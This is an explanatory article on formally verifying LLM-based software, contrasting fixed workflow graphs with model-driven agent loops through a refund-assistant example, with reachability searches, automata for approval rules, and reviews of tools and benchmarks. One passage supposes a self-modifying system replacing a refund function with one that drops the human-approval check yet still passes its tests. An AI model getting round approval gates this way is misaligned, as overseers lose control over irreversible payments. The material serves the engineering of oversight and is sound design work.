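# Formal analysis of workflow state machines versus open agent loops

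## Workflows, agent loops and what a formal check can prove

Formal analysis, also called formal verification, uses mathematical methods to establish what a computer system can and cannot do. Engineers apply it to processor designs, network protocols and other systems where ordinary testing would miss too much. Researchers have more recently applied it to software built around large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on the subject from 2022 to 2026. Interest has grown because much of this software now looks things up, sends messages and spends money as well as writing text, often over many steps, and the people who deploy it want some assurance about those steps before a customer triggers them.

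How much assurance a formal check can give depends a great deal on whether a programmer writes down the order of the steps in advance or the program uses the model's output to choose each next step.

### Tool calls and who decides the next step

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot by itself access a shop's order database. To give it access, a developer writes a tool, an ordinary function such as "look up an order", and tells the model the tool's name, purpose and arguments. Instead of a normal answer, the model can then produce a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The program around the model reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model sees next. LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph framework, notes in its documentation that the model generates the arguments tools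 receive. This matters because the same tool can issue a refund of $40 or $4,000, depending on those arguments.

The best-known distinction between workflows and agents comes from *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 Anthropic post by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. They define workflows as systems in which models and tools run through "predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

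A workflow may still contain many model calls. For example, a model might read a customer's message and label it a complaint or a refund request, and the code then sends the message down the matching branch. The model's answer affects which path the run takes, but a programmer wrote all the paths.

The usual way to build an agent is a loop. The program sends the model the conversation so far and the list of tools. If the model answers with a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the result and calls the model again. If the answer contains no tool call, the loop ends, which is also one of the standard exits in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*. Developers commonly cap the number of rounds. The orchestrator is whatever decides which step comes next, which is code in a workflow and the model in an agent loop.

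Anthropic recommended workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. It also warned that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. The distinction was slightly blurry from the start. In one pattern that the post classifies as a workflow, a central model breaks a task into subtasks that weren't defined in advance and assigns them to other models, which looks much like a model directing its own process.

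Two years on, the distinction between workflows and agents has lasted better than the vocabulary. LangChain's *Workflows and Agents* quoted Anthropic's wording, and the company's current documentation keeps the same division. In its Agent Framework documentation, Microsoft describes a spectrum from "model decides everything" to "code decides everything", and adds that most production systems combine the two, with a fixed graph for the overall process and agents inside some steps. In November 2026, a run of YouTube videos announced that Anthropic had told developers to stop building agents. Ganglani (2026), in *Anthropic Agents vs Workflows*, went back to the original post and found that it still separated workflows from agents, with a new note that much of the tooling it described had changed.

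In *Building effective agents*, a blog entry about a post of the same name, Simon Willison complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. "Workflow" now has several meanings too. OpenAI uses it for the sequence of steps that meets a user's goal, whoever chooses them, so an agent carries out workflows. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Code, its coding agent, a feature called dynamic workflows, in which the model writes a script for the task and a separate program runs it. Anthropic says this differs from ordinary agent work in "who holds the plan".

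For formal analysis, it is useful to define a workflow narrowly, as a system whose possible steps and transitions exist in code or in a graph before it runs. A dynamic workflow meets this definition once the model has finished writing the script. Someone can check the script whether a model or a person wrote it.

### A refund assistant, built twice

Suppose a shop wants an assistant to handle refund requests. The assistant has four tools. `look_up_order` fetches an order's record. `ask_human` asks a member of staff to approve a proposed refund and returns yes or no. `issue_refund` pays out a given amount on a given order, and `send_reply` writes to the customer.

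The shop's only rule, rule R, is that a refund above $100 must come after human approval for that order. Real deployments have similar rules. OpenAI lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight, at least until the developer has grounds to trust the agent.

Under R, asking for approval does not count as approval, so a $250 refund made after a member of staff has said no is a breach. Approval for order 1042 does not cover order 1043. Two $60 refunds on the same order comply with R even if no human saw either of them, and a single approval covers every later refund on that order. A shop might well object to both of these results, but it would then have to write a different rule, because a checker tests only the rule it is given.

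In the workflow version, a programmer has laid out eight nodes and the moves between them:

| Node | Can lead to |
|---|---|
| start | classify |
| classify | look_up_order |
| look_up_order | decide |
| decide | ask_human, issue_refund or send_reply |
| ask_human | issue_refund or send_reply |
| issue_refund | send_reply |
| send_reply | end |
| end | nothing |

There are exactly four routes from start to end. All of them begin with start, classify, look_up_order and decide, and finish with send_reply and end. In between, a run can ask a human and then refund, ask a human and not refund, refund without asking, or do neither. The table does not record why a run takes one branch rather than another. It allows the move from ask_human to issue_refund whatever the member of staff answered, so the code has to check the answer.

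The loop version has the same four tools and no table. The program gives the model the customer's message and the tool descriptions, and the model calls any tool in any sequence until it stops. It may look up the order three times or issue a refund before asking. Even ignoring the arguments, there are over a million possible sequences of ten calls.

### States, traces and two kinds of property

To prove anything about either version, one needs a precise description of what it can do. The standard one has only a few parts.

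A state is a snapshot of everything that affects what can happen next, for example "order 1042 found, $250 requested, no approval yet". A transition system is a set of states, a starting state and the allowed moves between states. In the refund assistant, when staff say yes, the system moves from the example state to one that differs only in having an approval. A node in the table is only part of a state, because a run can reach issue_refund with or without an approval, and that difference matters for rule R.

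A trace is one sequence of states or actions that a run can produce, such as start, classify, look_up_order, decide, send_reply, end. The service described in Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* records each run's trace in an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, from which an engineer can reconstruct the whole run. Formal analysis covers every trace the system could produce, not just the one logged for a particular run.

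In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider gave the definitions the field still relies on. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. If the program halts, its last state repeats forever. A program has a property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set.

A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P. Rule R is a safety property because once the assistant has paid $250 on order 1042 without approval, the rule is broken, and approval a minute later does not change that. Anyone can find the breach, and the step where it occurred, from the first few steps of the log.

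A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, such as "the customer eventually gets a reply". Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that puts the whole sequence in P, so no finite trace can refute it. For example, a customer who has waited a week without a reply may still get one tomorrow.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The two need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one typically looks for a quantity that shrinks as the run goes on and cannot shrink forever. A shop needs both kinds of claim, because an assistant that never does anything complies perfectly with rule R, a point the newsletter Computer Things makes about safety properties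 in general.

Temporal logic is a notation for writing such properties so that a program can check them. It adds words about time to ordinary logic, and three are enough here. "Always p" means p holds in every state of the trace. "Eventually p" means p holds now or in some later state. "p until q" means q holds in some state and p holds in every state before it.

For each order, rule R can be written as "either always no large refund, or no large refund until approval". The first option is needed because "until" requires that approval eventually happens. Without it, a run in which nobody approved anything would count as a breach, even if the customer only wanted $20. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, "until" combines a safety property with a liveness property, and R is only the safety property. If the state already records which orders have approval, R can be written more simply as "always,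 if a large refund goes out, its order has approval".

Slips like this are common enough to worry about. Dantas and colleagues cite results for nl2spec, a 2023 tool that uses language models to translate English requirements into temporal logic. In those results, it got 44.4% of the requirements right unaided and 86.11% when a person clarified the ambiguous parts. Newer models may well do better, but even a flawless checker gives false assurance if it checks the wrong formula.

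### Checking without running

The usual way to check whether software obeys a rule is to test it by running it on chosen inputs and observing what it does. Testing can only find faults on the paths the tests take. Static analysis examines the code or the graph without running it.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer building an assistant that sorts incoming email, drafts an answer and sends it. While revising the branch for normal-priority mail, the developer adds a drafting step but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Urgent mail still works, but normal mail silently stops at the draft stage, and a test will reveal this only if it includes a normal-priority message. A static check of the graph immediately finds the node with no way out and prints the path that leads to it.

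Testing has a further weakness when the system includes a language model. The same message can produce different choices on different runs, so a passed test does not settle what will happen the next time the same customer sends it. Tests are still worth having, and Anthropic urges extensive sandboxed testing for agents. They give evidence about how often things go wrong, but they do not prove that nothing can go wrong.

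Model checking is the most thorough method of this family. (The "model" is the transition system, not a language model.) For a safety property, the checker begins at the starting state, lists every state reachable in one move, then every state reachable from those, and continues until it finds no new ones. If it reaches a state that breaks the property, it returns the path that led there as the witness, which engineers value because they can use it to work out what to fix. If the search ends without finding such a state, no trace of the system breaks the property. For a liveness property, the checker instead looks for a cycle that a run could repeat forever without the required event ever happening.

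The search has to be finite, and the number of states grows quickly. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts give more than a billion combinations. Part of the skill is leaving out details that don't affect the property being checked. Rule R, for example, depends only on whether a refund is above $100, so a single yes-or-no fact can replace the exact amount.

Soundness and completeness describe how far a checker's verdict can be trusted. A checker is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold in every trace of the system. It is complete if it reports every property that holds, so it never raises a false alarm. (People who build bug-finding tools sometimes swap the two terms, since they treat a bug as the positive result.) Either is trivial to achieve alone, because a checker that rejects every system is sound and one that approves every system is complete, though both are useless.

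In practice, designers often give up some completeness to keep soundness. A checker that used only the table of nodes above, with no information about amounts, would find the route from decide straight to issue_refund and report a possible breach of R. The alarm would be false if the code at decide sends only refunds of $100 or less that way. This error is on the safe side because the checker allows for more traces than the program can produce.

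Checks of this kind also leave some questions open. Xavier and colleagues state that they verify the structure of a workflow, such as whether human review must occur between two sensitive actions, and do not try to prove that what a model writes is true. A proof of rule R would show that a person approved every large refund before it was issued, but the customer might still have lied about the broken kettle.

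In the workflow version, a checker can search a finite graph, and whether rule R holds depends on what the code does at two branches, decide and ask_human. The loop version has no such graph. For this reason, Dantas and colleagues call static verification before execution "structurally inapplicable" to agents that plan as they go, and recommend monitoring the run instead. That may go too far, because the programmer still chose the loop's four tools and wrote the code that carries out each call, all before the first customer writes in.

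## Where the model's choices sit in the architecture

Most real systems fall between the two refund assistants, and what a checker can prove about them depends on where the model makes choices.

In formal analysis, a state is nondeterministic if the system's description allows more than one next move from it without specifying which one happens. The refund workflow's decide node is nondeterministic to a checker that has only the table of nodes, though reading the node's code can rule out some moves. If a model makes the choice, there is no such code to read, so the checker has to allow for every option the model has.

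People often confuse where the model makes choices with how random those choices are. A language model writes its output in small pieces called tokens, and for each one it computes the probability of every candidate. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a less probable candidate. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, so in theory the same input gives the same output. In practice the output may still vary because of small numerical effects and the way servers group requests into batches, according to *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026).

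Even perfect repeatability would not help much with a proof. The refund loop would treat the same message the same way every time, but the developer would not have written its choices and would not know how it would handle a message nobody has sent yet. One extra word from the customer might lead to a refund without approval. By contrast, a checker can easily handle ordinary code that sends one refund in fifty, picked at random, to an auditor, because both branches are in the code.

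### Six places for the model's choices

Six arrangements cover most systems. The table puts them in rough order of how much the model decides.

| Placement | What the model decides | Fixed before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | The text or data inside a step | Every step, transition and branch condition |
| Guarded choice | Which listed transition to take | The list, and the conditions under which code accepts each move |
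| Loop inside a node | The tool calls within one step | The outer graph, the loop's tools, its limit and its exit check |
| Plan first | The order of steps, before any of them runs | The permitted steps and the program that executes the plan |
| Outer loop | Every next action | The tools and the code inside each one |
| Self-modification | Which steps and tools exist | The rule for accepting new code |

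When the refund assistant's model supplies only content, it reads the customer's message, returns a label and an order number, and later drafts the reply, while code does the rest. This design can still break rule R if the code compares $100 with an amount that the model extracted from the message. If the model reads $250 as $25, a large refund can go down the branch that skips approval. The comparison has to use the amount that `issue_refund` will pay.

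In a guarded choice, the model picks from `ask_human`, `issue_refund` and `send_reply` at the decide node, and code accepts `issue_refund` only if the amount is at most $100 or an approval is on record. Stately's *Coming from LangGraph* documents a library that works this way. The developer lists the allowed events, and the state machine rejects a choice that the current state does not accept. The version of Salesforce's Agentforce released in February 2026 instead removes the forbidden action from the model's list of tools. In Salesforce's bank transfer example, the transfer action is not on that list until a variable called `validation_passed` is true. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set that variable. Likewise, the refund assistant's approval must come from what `ask_human` returned, not from the model's summary of it.

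A loop inside a node leaves more choices to the model. *Inside the Scaffold*, a 2026 study of the source code of 13 coding agents, describes this design in Prometheus, where the model selects tools freely within each node and conditions in code govern the moves between nodes. Mandl and colleagues call the general idea a deterministic envelope. It begins at an accepted state and ends at an exit check, and the model may take any path in between. A result that fails the check never becomes part of the official state. Before the run, the developer specifies which properties of the result matter to the rest of the process and what conditions they must meet, and records the configuration, including the prompt, the model version and the permissions.

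In the worked example, a coding agent has to add bank account number validation to a payment system under seven exit conditions. Two runs produce differently structured code and both pass. A third uses a library outside the approved list and fails, even though its code may well work. The envelope protects only what the exit conditions check. None of them covers lowercase account numbers, so two accepted versions could handle those differently.

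An exit check also comes too late to prevent anything the loop has already done to the outside world. Mandl and colleagues therefore check irreversible actions before they happen. For the shop, this means keeping `issue_refund` out of the loop. The model can look up orders as often as its limit allows, then submit a proposal with an order, an amount and a reason. Ordinary code then asks staff for approval before paying the refund. Mandl and colleagues have proposed the envelope but have not tested it.

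In the plan-first arrangement, the model writes the whole sequence of steps ("look up order 1042, ask for approval of $250, refund if yes, reply"), and a program then executes it. Anthropic's dynamic workflows use this arrangement, since the script is complete before its first step runs.

The outer loop is the second refund assistant from the previous section. Developers usually constrain it by putting fixed procedures inside the tools. Suppose the developer replaces `ask_human` and `issue_refund` with a single tool, `request_refund`, whose code asks staff about any amount above $100 and pays it only if they agree. The model still decides whether and when to call the tool, but no sequence of calls can produce a large unapproved refund, provided nothing else in the system can pay. The table's order is therefore not a ranking by safety, since this loop satisfies rule R and a content-only workflow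 with the wrong amount in its comparison does not.

The model has the most influence over the architecture when it can rewrite the program's own code. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model proposes a replacement for a function that fails some of its tests. The program installs the replacement if it passes every test, and from then on the new function runs like any other code. In the refund assistant, if no test covers a $250 refund that staff have refused, a new version of `request_refund` could drop the check and still pass. A proof about the old version would not apply to the replacement.

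### The argument that code should own the loop

Qi and colleagues, most of them at City University of Hong Kong, also make the best-developed recent case for keeping control away from the model. It goes roughly like this:

1. Looping, branching and sequencing are correct only if the computer carries them out exactly as specified.
2. A model that decides what to do next samples the decision from a probability distribution, so each decision has some chance of being wrong.
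3. Over a long run these chances compound. A stronger model makes fewer errors per step, but the errors it does make still compound.
4. So code should own the loop, and the model should work only inside steps that need reasoning.

Their example is a task that fetches eight web pages, summarizes each and writes a report. A model that runs the loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early, whereas a three-line loop in code fetches all eight. They also object that the model must reread a transcript that grows with every step. In their design, each call receives only the chain of calls above it and short summaries of finished calls.

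The point about exact execution fits the eight pages well. It fits less well when deciding what to do next requires judgment, such as whether a customer's story about a broken kettle warrants rechecking the order history. The point about sampling is stronger than necessary, since the argument requires only that the model is sometimes wrong, which can happen even at temperature zero. The argument depends mostly on errors compounding, which can be tested.

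### Do errors really compound?

Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services, used the same reasoning in December 2026 when introducing Greenlight, a service that checks agents' actions against rules. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes him as saying that a 0.1% error rate across 1,000 loops means about a 35% success rate. The figure is closer to 37%, which is 0.999 to the power 1,000, if each loop succeeds with probability 0.999 and all 1,000 must succeed.

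This calculation assumes that every step is necessary, that no error can be undone and that errors are independent. Relaxing these assumptions changes the answer greatly. If the agent catches and reverses nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.01% and the success rate rises to about 90%. If instead all the errors fall in one run in a thousand, in which every step goes wrong, the average error rate is still 0.1%, but 99.9% of runs succeed.

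In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) treat the simple formula as a baseline and build a slightly richer model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. In their illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without failing. If contaminated runs have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do.

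The most direct test is *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), which gave 19 models tasks that involve calling web services, both singly and in chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If failures were independent, it would have completed about 35% of the 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7%. Across all the models, excluding groups of tasks with suspect chains, the predicted completion rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

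Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some of that gap comes from the grading, because a chain does not require the agent to redo every intermediate subtask. Successful runs on the longest chains made a median of only 14 calls, so "20 steps" overstates what the agent had to get right. The other likely cause is that a model that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the rest. Longer chains still had lower pass rates than single subtasks, which passed 93% of the time.

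Other evidence suggests that errors make later errors more likely, which is another problem for long runs. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent built on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks may explain part of this gap, since they cause more initial failures and more failures to recover. In their own sample of 95 failed runs, 72% contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly concludes that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse an early mistake.

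*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) makes the best case for steady compounding. It shows that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time could explain how success declines on longer tasks. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The essay describes its own evidence as only suggestive. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding a useful null model and gives the alternative as runs that either go fine or derail badly. That seems right. Long runs do fail more often, but the 37% should not be treated as a forecast.

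Errors still compound when code controls the loop. If a program calls a model for 1,000 judgments, and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 37% by the same arithmetic. Code prevents control errors, such as skipping the fifth page, but it doesn't prevent the model from summarizing the fourth page badly.

The argument is still partly right. A shop can't prove that rule R holds in every run if it relies on a model that nearly always asks first, even if the run has only three steps. It can get that proof from code that refuses unapproved large refunds. This is a reason to put code at the payment step, but it doesn't show that code must control the whole loop.

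### What the experiments compare

Qi and colleagues support their design with a result on OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer. Their agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 86.8% with at most 15 steps. On the public leaderboard, the same model scored 72.1% with at most 100 steps.

The 86.8% covers three of the benchmark's domains, while the leaderboard figure appears to cover all of them, so it is fairer to compare domain by domain. The gap remains large: 93.5% against 78.5% in the Chrome browser, 80.0% against 60.2% on tasks that span several applications, and 100% against 91.7% on operating system tasks. According to the project's page, *GUI Agent Harness*, the 80.0% includes partial credit and covers only 91 of 101 tasks, because the team lacked credentials for the other ten. Counting those ten as failures would lower the score to about 72%, still above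 the leaderboard's 60.2%.

A bigger problem is that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who controls the loop. In each "step", the agent observes the screen, verifies its previous action, plans and then acts, so 15 steps involve much more work than 15 actions. The model decides the next action during planning, so this is a loop inside a node. The design also includes extra checking and a separate detector for items on the screen, and any of these features might explain the improvement.

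Changing the software around a model can greatly affect performance without moving control from the model to code. In *LoopsBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, the same model scored 13.4% in OpenAI's Codex loop and 4.5% in the simpler mini-swe-agent loop, in the same setting. *Inside the Scaffold* classes both loops as model-driven. *StateAct*, which uses a model-led main agent that works mostly through code instead of screenshots, raised Claude Opus 4.8 from 20.6% to 26.9% on OSWorld 2.0. Models on their own have also come close to the best systems. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 alone at 86.0% and the best system at 90.2%.

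Lwin and Kumar (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*. They translated programs from COBOL, an old business programming language, into Python, using the same three models, prompts and tools, and varied only whether a fixed workflow or the model controlled the order of work. Fixed control matched the original programs' outputs slightly more often, by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, and did a little better in its worst runs. It also used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. For one group of programs, a successful translation cost about $40 under fixed control and more than $140 under the model's control. But the share of runs that passed every test was 1.6 to 3.4 points higher when the model was in control, which might matter more than average accuracy to someone who just wants a working program.

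*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks like the opposite of what Qi and colleagues would predict. Dennis and colleagues wrote flowcharts for travel booking, technical support and insurance claims, and ran 200 simulated conversations per method on each. With the whole flowchart in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 11.5% of travel conversations, 0.5% of support conversations and 5% of insurance conversations. The same model inside a LangGraph graph, which showed it one node at a time, failed in 24%, 9% and 17%, respectively. A model from another company, used as a second judge, also preferred the whole-flowchart version on task success, accuracy and consistency.

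However, the model still chose the path through the graph in this experiment. Each branching point triggered another model call to decide the next step, and many of the failures came from wrong choices there. The experiment shows that a model routes badly when it sees only a fragment of the procedure. It provides little evidence about branches that code decides. The conversations also used no tools, and Dennis and colleagues allow that orchestration may help when an agent has to act on outside systems, which is the refund assistant's whole job.

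Across these comparisons, fixed control has an advantage in cost and steadiness on work with known stages, but no clear advantage in how often it completes the job. None of the comparisons measures how often an agent breaks a rule like R.

### When nobody knows the steps in advance

Qi and colleagues limit their claim to workflows with a known structure. They do not dispute that fully exploratory tasks, such as brainstorming or research without defined stages, may go better when the model chooses the next step. Lwin and Kumar say much the same about exploratory code changes and incomplete specifications.

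This concession covers a lot of ground. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug usually can't list the files it should open, because what is in one file determines which is worth opening next. Nine of the 13 coding agents in *Inside the Scaffold* let the model choose the tools and direct the exploration, and only two leave the sequence entirely to code. (Those two do exist, and Wang and colleagues cite one of them, Agentless, as evidence that simpler control can be preferable.)

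Even a refund request can fall outside the routes a workflow provides. Suppose a customer writes that a gift arrived damaged, that the buyer has since moved, and that the refund should be split equally between two cards. None of the workflow's four routes fits. A programmer can add a branch for later cases, but this customer gets the wrong treatment or waits for a human. Exact execution is useful only if the steps are right, because the workflow also reproduces its author's oversights. A model that chooses the next step can at least look at the order and ask a sensible question.

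Some teams let the model choose the steps at first and write the graph afterwards. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) extracts fixed workflows from the records of successful agent runs. It estimates that work requiring 10,000 to 50,000 tokens when agents orchestrate it requires none once it is ordinary code. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account from the company Imprint, describes a model-led workflow that was supposed to mark merged code changes in a chat channel. It sometimes marked unmerged changes, which reviewers then ignored, so the engineer replaced it with a script. The company still starts every workflow with the model in charge and rewrites only those that prove unreliable or slow.

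For open-ended work, Qi and colleagues propose a loop in which the program controls the step limit and stopping checks. The two sides then disagree mainly about the outermost layer. That layer may matter less to the shop than it seems. The shop can't list every route a refund conversation might take, but it knows in advance that none may include a $250 payment that staff haven't approved.

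## Checking an explicit workflow graph

The refund workflow has eight nodes and ten arrows, so anyone can check it by eye. Going through the algorithms step by step is still useful because the same searches work on a graph with thousands of nodes, and what they miss is much easier to see on a small one.

### Searching forwards and backwards

Most of the checks use breadth-first search, as a model checker does, but they search nodes instead of full states. In the refund workflow, a forward search from start reaches classify, then look_up_order, then decide, then ask_human, issue_refund and send_reply together, and finally end. Counting start, that is all eight nodes, so every step is reachable.

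If a programmer added a fraud check but forgot to draw an arrow into it, the search would finish without reaching it. The framework may not catch this mistake. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which LangGraph compiles a graph with an unconnected node and raises no error. An unreachable step is sometimes leftover code, but it may also be a fraud check that everyone at the shop believes is running.

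A backward search follows the arrows in reverse from end. In the refund workflow, it finds send_reply, then decide, ask_human and issue_refund, then look_up_order, classify and start. Any node that the forward search finds and the backward search misses is a trap, because a run can reach it but can never finish from there. The refund workflow has no traps.

The simplest trap is a dead end, a node other than end with no arrow out of it, like the unconnected drafting step in the email assistant. A checker can find dead ends just by scanning the list of arrows. But a loop can trap a run even though every node in it has an arrow out. In Chen and colleagues' main example, a node called analyze passes its work to verify, and verify always passes it back to analyze. The dead-end check misses this loop, but the backward search reveals it because the search never reaches either node. Chen and colleagues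 connect the example to a reported incident in which a runaway loop of agents cost $47,000, when a bounded run should have cost less than $50.

If a graph passes the backward search, every reachable node has a route to the end node. A run might still never take that route, because a loop can repeat indefinitely even if it has an exit. Ruling this out requires a limit on the loop.

### Deleting the human node

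To test whether every route to a refund passes through a human, the checker deletes ask_human and all its arrows, then searches forwards from start again. If it can't reach issue_refund any more, every route there went through ask_human. In the refund workflow it can, and the search returns this witness:

start, classify, look_up_order, decide, issue_refund

This may be the false alarm described earlier, since the search doesn't cover the checks in the code at `decide`. The witness still identifies the one branch that somebody has to read.

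A better fix is to put the distinction into the graph by replacing `issue_refund` with two nodes: `small_refund`, whose code rejects any amount above $100, and `large_refund`, whose only incoming arrow is from `ask_human`. Deleting `ask_human` now makes `large_refund` unreachable, so the check passes. The shop now depends on one comparison inside `small_refund` instead of on `decide` choosing the right branch.

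Agentproof, Xavier and colleagues' tool, offers this deletion search as an option, and the developer has to list the sensitive tools to use it. The default human-gate check tests only whether the graph contains a human node anywhere. The original refund workflow passes this default check despite the bypass, so a developer could easily take "pass" to mean that the human gate can't be bypassed.

Chen and colleagues found a bypass like this in a real project, OpenAIWorkshop, where a workflow returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer. The maintainers have since fixed it.

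### Turning an ordering rule into an automaton

Deleting nodes works for rules of the form "nothing gets to this step except through that one". But if the shop also wants a refusal to cancel any earlier approval, the order of the two answers matters, and deleting nodes can't capture that order.

The general method turns the rule into an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a run's events one at a time and changes state according to a table. "No refund before ask_human" needs three states, called waiting, asked and broken. The automaton starts in waiting. From there, ask_human moves it permanently to asked, and issue_refund moves it permanently to broken. Any other event leaves it in waiting.

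The checker then searches the graph and the automaton together. Instead of visiting nodes, it visits pairs made of a node and the automaton's state after reading that node. This combination is called a product. With 8 nodes and 3 states there are at most 24 pairs, and a full search reaches 13 of them:

| Node | waiting | asked | broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | reached | | |
| classify | reached | | |
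| look_up_order | reached | | |
| decide | reached | | |
| ask_human | | reached | |
| issue_refund | | reached | reached |
| send_reply | reached | reached | reached |
| end | reached | reached | reached |

The pair of issue_refund and broken is the violation. The search can stop when it reaches this pair, and tracing its steps back to start gives the same witness as the deletion did. The row for send_reply shows that the product keeps the node's three possible histories separate, whereas a plain search without the automaton would visit the node only once.

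These checks take little computation. A forward or backward search examines each node and each arrow at most once, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the graph. The refund workflow has 18 nodes and arrows in total. For a search of the product, this bound is multiplied by the number of automaton states, giving 54.

Adding rules greatly increases the computation only if they are combined carelessly. Joining ten three-state rules with "and" can produce an automaton with 59,049 states, while checking them separately gives the same answer with at most 30 node-state pairs per node.

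### What Agentproof found

Agentproof converts workflows from four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit) into a common graph format, then runs six checks on the graph. Its results depend on the conversion being accurate. Four checks test whether a run can reach every exit, whether every reachable node can reach an exit, whether there are dead ends and whether a human node exists. The other two check the graph's annotations, testing whether every arrow out of a routing node is labeled "conditional" and whether every tool node lists its tools by name.

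On an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds, 26 times as long as on one of 1,000 nodes. The program's running time therefore grows faster than linearly, although the algorithms themselves are linear. Xavier and colleagues attribute this to the way their code scans the arrows in the two bookkeeping checks. The slowdown hardly matters in practice, since the workflows in their benchmark have between 5 and 12 nodes.

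Xavier and colleagues wrote all 18 of those workflows themselves, based on common patterns and known mistakes in the frameworks' examples and tutorials. Five had structural defects. Two had dead ends, one had brainstorming agents that took turns forever, one had a router with unlabelled arrows, and one had a tool node with no tools. Ten had no human node. Xavier and colleagues count one of these ten as a false alarm, because the workflow was low-risk, and report a precision of 0.75 for the human-node check. This implies that three were clear violations and the other six were arguable.

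The same benchmark gives a small example of why searching is better than sampling. Xavier and colleagues generated ten random traces per workflow and tested them against 15 ordering rules. The product search found every forbidden call and every missing follow-up step that the traces revealed. It also found a missing human review in a workflow where all ten traces happened to avoid the bad path.

The defects in the benchmark were planted, so five in 18 is not an estimate of how often real workflows are broken, as the paper notes. The benchmark also can't show what share of real bugs these checks would miss, because people who plant defects to test a tool mostly plant the kinds it looks for.

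Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks and classified 783 of them as bugs in a workflow's logic. Only about a quarter of these bugs were visible in the shape of the graph. The rest depended on what the steps do, such as whether an input is mandatory or what happens when two steps write to the same variable.

They then wrote an analyzer, APSIS, and tested it on 135 buggy workflows, each paired with its repaired version. All 135 buggy versions had passed the frameworks' own validation. With structural patterns alone, APSIS caught half of the bugs. This is more than the earlier figure of a quarter, probably because APSIS's structural patterns also cover data types and misspelled step names, and because the test set included only reproducible bugs. Adding descriptions of how the steps behave raised the share to 84%, with false alarms on 8% of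 the repaired versions. Three language models given the same workflows caught between 77% and 88% of the bugs, but they also falsely flagged between half and two-thirds of the repaired versions.

The issue reports are a selected sample too. People report only the bugs they notice, and Chen and colleagues counted only those that are visible in the static graph. More impressively, APSIS found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 public projects, and the maintainers confirmed or fixed all of them. In one of these bugs, in NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit, a workflow's last step had no arrow to the end, which a backward search done by hand would have found.

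### Asking is not approval

Suppose the programmer redraws the refund workflow so that only ask_human leads to large_refund. The deletion and product checks will both pass, even if the code continues to large_refund after the human says no. This is because both checks test only whether the workflow visits ask_human, while rule R is about the human's answer.

To fix this, the programmer adds two nodes after `ask_human`, `approved` and `refused`, so that the graph records the answer. Only `approved` leads to `large_refund`, and `refused` leads to `send_reply`. The checker deletes `approved` instead of `ask_human`, or uses an automaton that leaves its waiting state only on `approved`. The proof then depends on one condition in the code, that a run enters `approved` only if staff said yes to this refund.

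Agentproof's rule language includes decision events, such as `decision:approve`, but they help only while the workflow is running. When Agentproof searches a graph, a tool node produces the names of its tools, and any other node produces only its kind, such as "human". Approval and rejection therefore look identical in the static check. To distinguish them, a developer would have to make approval a separate tool node.

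An approval also has to apply to the right order. In a project called OctoBot, Chen and colleagues found that several runs shared one slot for a run's identifier, so a person's approval could resume the wrong run. In the shop, a yes for order 1042 might release the money for order 1043. The graph is correct in such a case, and a search that follows one run at a time won't find the bug. APSIS found it by looking at shared data. Its rules for human checkpoints wouldn't have helped, because they concern where checkpoints are placed (for instance, whether one comes before any agent has done any work), not what the person answers.

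### Approval that comes too late

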